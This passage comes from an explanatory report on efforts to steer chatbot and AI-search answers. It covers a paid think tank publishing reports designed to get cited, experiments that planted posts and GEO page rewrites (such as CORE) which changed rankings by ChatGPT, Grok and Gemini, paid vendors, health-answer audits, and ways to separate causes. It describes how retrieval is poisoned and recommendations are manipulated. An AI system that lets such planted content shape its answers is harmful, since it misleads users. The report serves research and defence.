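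Israel also paid another firm, Piro Inc., to run a think tank called the Hanover Institute. The institute published 124 reports on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism in nine days, using technology designed to get content cited by chatbots (Wullman, *124 reports in nine days*, 2026). Many of the titles read like a user's question. *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Novara Media, 2026) gives the example "Who Is the Aggressor in the Israel-Palestine Conflict?" and puts the cost of the campaign at $100,000.

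These reports are good evidence that somebody paid for the content and intended it to influence chatbots. There is also some evidence that it reached them, since YAC News reports that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have cited it. But a few citations among many opposing sources might not change an answer's stance.

OECD's *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, goes further, stating that the campaign directly affected AI outputs. However, an AI system wrote that summary, which gives no measurement of answers before and after the campaign. Public evidence confirms the attempt to influence AI outputs but doesn't establish its effect.

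### Planting harmless posts

Researchers can learn more about cause and effect by publishing pages themselves. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested ten services this way in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and several Chinese ones. They first recorded which sites the services cited, then published articles on popular platforms that accept posts from the public. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers that would reveal its influence if they turned up in an answer.

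They published nine articles on each of three topics in April 2026 and asked the services about them every day. The table gives results for the first week, counting each service's answers only from the day it first cited one of the articles.

| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a distinctive detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
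| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Existing matter of opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The opinion topic matters most here. There were 1,004 answers across the three topics, or about 335 per topic. On the opinion topic, only 16 answers (about 5%) cited an article, and about 1% repeated a distinctive detail. Even these low figures overstate how often answers used the articles, because they exclude the seven services that never cited one.

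This effect is much weaker than in the laboratory attacks, probably because many pages on the topic already existed. But nine articles are a small campaign, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure stance, which could shift even if the answer didn't repeat a marked phrase.

Where articles were published affected answers more than how many there were. In all five comparisons on obscure local topics, a single article on a frequently cited platform showed up in answers before a matching article elsewhere. On the best of the rarely cited platforms, it took 20 posts to show up at all, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog had no visible effect within a week. A campaign that publishes on its own new website may therefore gain less from publishing many articles than its budget suggests.

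However, publishing on frequently cited sites is often easy. Of 22 publishing platforms connected with such sites, 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting.

### Rewritten product pages

Companies can try to change AI recommendations through generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing or rewriting pages so that AI services feature them more prominently. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GEO with 80 fictional brands on a public website. Each brand had six products with identical specifications and prices within 0.2% of a base price. One product had its original description and reviews, and the other five had versions rewritten by different GEO methods.

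The researchers gave each service the six web addresses and asked it to rank the products. The most successful method, CORE, repeatedly revises a page's text using feedback from earlier rankings. The table shows how often three versions came first. If the text made no difference, each would come first about 17% of the time.

| Service | Original page | CORE rewrite | Rewrite with added statistics |
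|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 2.5% | 76.3% | 10.0% |
| Grok (Expert mode) | 0.0% | 67.5% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking | 10.0% | 66.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the text directly | 44.9% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

Page text can change what a deployed service recommends. The effect depends on the model, and the rewriting that worked best on three services was usually the least effective with Claude. CORE had an advantage on ChatGPT because it was tuned using ChatGPT's rankings, but it also did well on Grok and Gemini without that advantage.

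The test supplied the page addresses, so it skipped the hardest step for a real seller, getting the service to find the page. CORE's share of first places fell to 46.3% when ChatGPT got only the address of the brand's main page and had to open the products from there. The test also gives little evidence of how a rewritten page would do against well-known brands with independent reviews.

The results also varied between runs in ways that are hard to explain. With equal prices and a random order of addresses, CORE came first on Gemini for 82.5% of brands. In two runs with fixed orders, it came first for only 23.8% when its page was listed last and 28.8% when its page was listed first. Position can hardly account for this, because even if CORE had come first every time from the four middle positions, its average over all six would have been only about 75%. Something else probably differed between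 the runs, perhaps the service itself.

The model's existing knowledge of brands may affect its answers more than any page it retrieves. Rijo (2026), in *Brands named in ChatGPT's own query win mentions 33x more often*, describes an analysis of the searches ChatGPT writes before answering. In 21 of 27 cases, the first search named brands that the user hadn't mentioned. Brands in that search reached the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that appeared only in the retrieved pages. The sample is small, and ChatGPT may name a brand first because it is the best match for the request, but the difference suggests that a new company is at a large disadvantage.

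### Marketing and deception

When a watchmaker rewrites its page to explain more clearly who a watch is for, that is ordinary marketing. Inventing test results, presenting the seller's words as a customer's, or hiding who paid for the page is deception. An AI service may reward both kinds of rewriting, and most tests don't separate them.

In Kong and colleagues' study, the method that added statistics was allowed to make them up. An automatic checker flagged all 80 of that method's descriptions but only one of CORE's, so inventing numbers was neither necessary for success nor especially effective. However, the checker examined only the numbers in the descriptions. All five methods also rewrote seven customer reviews per product, which a real seller couldn't honestly do. The study doesn't show how much CORE would gain from rewriting the description alone.

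Deception can also promote bad products. In a laboratory test, *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting sellers' pages made AI agents recommend flawed products up to 83.2 percentage points more often. Telling the model to flag questionable content is a simple precaution that may help. In *E-GEO* (2025), this instruction put openly manipulative pages at a disadvantage and pushed the optimised pages towards ordinary prose.

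Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that advertised more visibility in AI answers, some for as little as $29 a month. According to the paper's list of providers, all 13 offered to write or rewrite content and six offered to spread it across several sites, but the paper's text gives these numbers as 11 and three. The companies' claims of success come from their own advertising.

To see what a buyer gets, the researchers paid one vendor 14 dollars to promote an invented scientific technique. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five public platforms, from accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. Within another hour, Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. The method can therefore work on a subject nobody else has written about, but this test did not examine whether 14 dollars would change which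 phone or watch a chatbot recommends.

### Health answers

Health audits focus on whether answers are accurate and their sources reputable. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. When an AI Overview and a featured snippet (a short extract from one web page) appeared on the same results page, they were inconsistent with each other 33% of the time. Only 11% of the AI Overviews included a medical safeguard. Both features draw on Google's view of the web, so at least some of the inconsistency must come from how they choose pages or write answers.

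Answer engines can choose odd sources. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) found that Google's health summaries cited YouTube more than any other website. The ten most-cited channels included The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel, but not the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examines the quality of the sources cited in Google's medical summaries, whether they support the text, and how accurate the answers are.

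None of these audits measures whether answers on vaccines, treatments or diets become more one-sided when the retrieved pages do. This gap is serious because health sources can be one-sided even when nobody is trying to influence AI. For example, clinics that sell a new treatment may write most of the pages about it, while doctors who doubt it publish nothing.

To audit this question, researchers would label the stance of each retrieved page and each answer, then compare both with an independent medical review. Without the review, they could mistake a correct answer for a slanted one.

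### Separating the possible causes

Suppose a chatbot's answers about a school vaccine mandate lean against it. A campaign might have planted pages, or opponents might simply write more than supporters. The ranking system might rank the opponents' sites higher, or the model might have learned the view in training. Reading the answers and their citations doesn't show which explanation is right. The cited page often doesn't help either, because it doesn't reveal who paid for it or why, as Liu and colleagues point out.

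A few comparisons would narrow the possibilities.

| Comparison | How to read it |
|---|---|
| The same questions with web search off and on | A lean that exists with search off probably comes from the model or its instructions |
| The retrieved pages and a broad sample of published pages on the topic | If the retrieved pages lean further, the ranking adds to the tilt. If both lean equally, the tilt reflects what people publish |
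| The retrieved pages with and without those from a known campaign | If removing the campaign's pages reduces the lean, they contributed to it |

Researchers would need to repeat each comparison many times, because answers vary from one run to the next. They would also need access to the same model outside the chatbot, so they could choose which pages it reads.

Comparing a model's answers with search on and off doesn't fully isolate the effect of search, because a campaign could also influence the model through its training data. Dnevni avaz's *Umjetna inteligencija pod pritiskom* (2026) reports that content from the pro-Israel network has also entered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training.

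Asking the same questions before and after a documented campaign would test deliberate placement more directly, but services also change for other reasons. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. If a service was updated during a campaign, researchers making a simple before-and-after comparison might mistake the update's effects for the campaign's.

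A comparison group deals with part of this problem. Let $T$ be the average stance of answers to questions that the campaign targets, and $C$ the average for similar questions that it doesn't. The estimated effect is

$$(T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose that, on the scale from −1 to +1, the targeted answers move from +0.10 to +0.30 while the comparison answers move from +0.05 to +0.15. The campaign's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. For Gaza, the comparison questions should be about the same war, since news from the war could change all the answers. If the campaign also affects the comparison answers, the estimate will be too low.

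This requires answers saved before the campaign began. Researchers could regularly record answers on a fixed set of controversies, along with the cited pages, so that they have a baseline when a new campaign is discovered.

They could also run a small campaign of their own and then reverse it. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more. By the day after deletion, answers on the opinion topic no longer cited the articles, although Doubao continued to cite deleted articles about the invented concept. Labelling the stance of the answers before publication, during the campaign and after deletion would test steering directly. The most responsible topic would be a harmless dispute, such as pineapple on pizza, which *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* uses as its low-stakes control.

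### What providers say they do

Google has the most explicit public rule. Its spam policies list "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example of spam. Google added this wording on 15 May 2026, and PPC Land (2026) notes that the change applies existing rules to AI answers without creating new ones. Google defines spam as techniques used to deceive users or manipulate its systems. Mass-produced pages written only to attract citations might qualify, but a pressure group's one-sided articles probably wouldn't if they were accurate and openly published.

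Other companies gave NPR more general descriptions of their approach. OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, including that they should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. That guidance suits questions of fact better than questions of value. Anthropic said it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or a source has a particular viewpoint. Microsoft said it grounds its answers in search results and encourages users to check the sources. Meta mentioned filtering its training data and training its models for safety.

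Microsoft's summaries stopped appearing for the failed queries NPR had shared with it. Removing individual answers is a reasonable response to a false story, but it wouldn't do much against a campaign that spreads its influence over hundreds of related questions. In their statements to NPR, none of the companies mentioned checking whether the sources for a whole topic have become one-sided.
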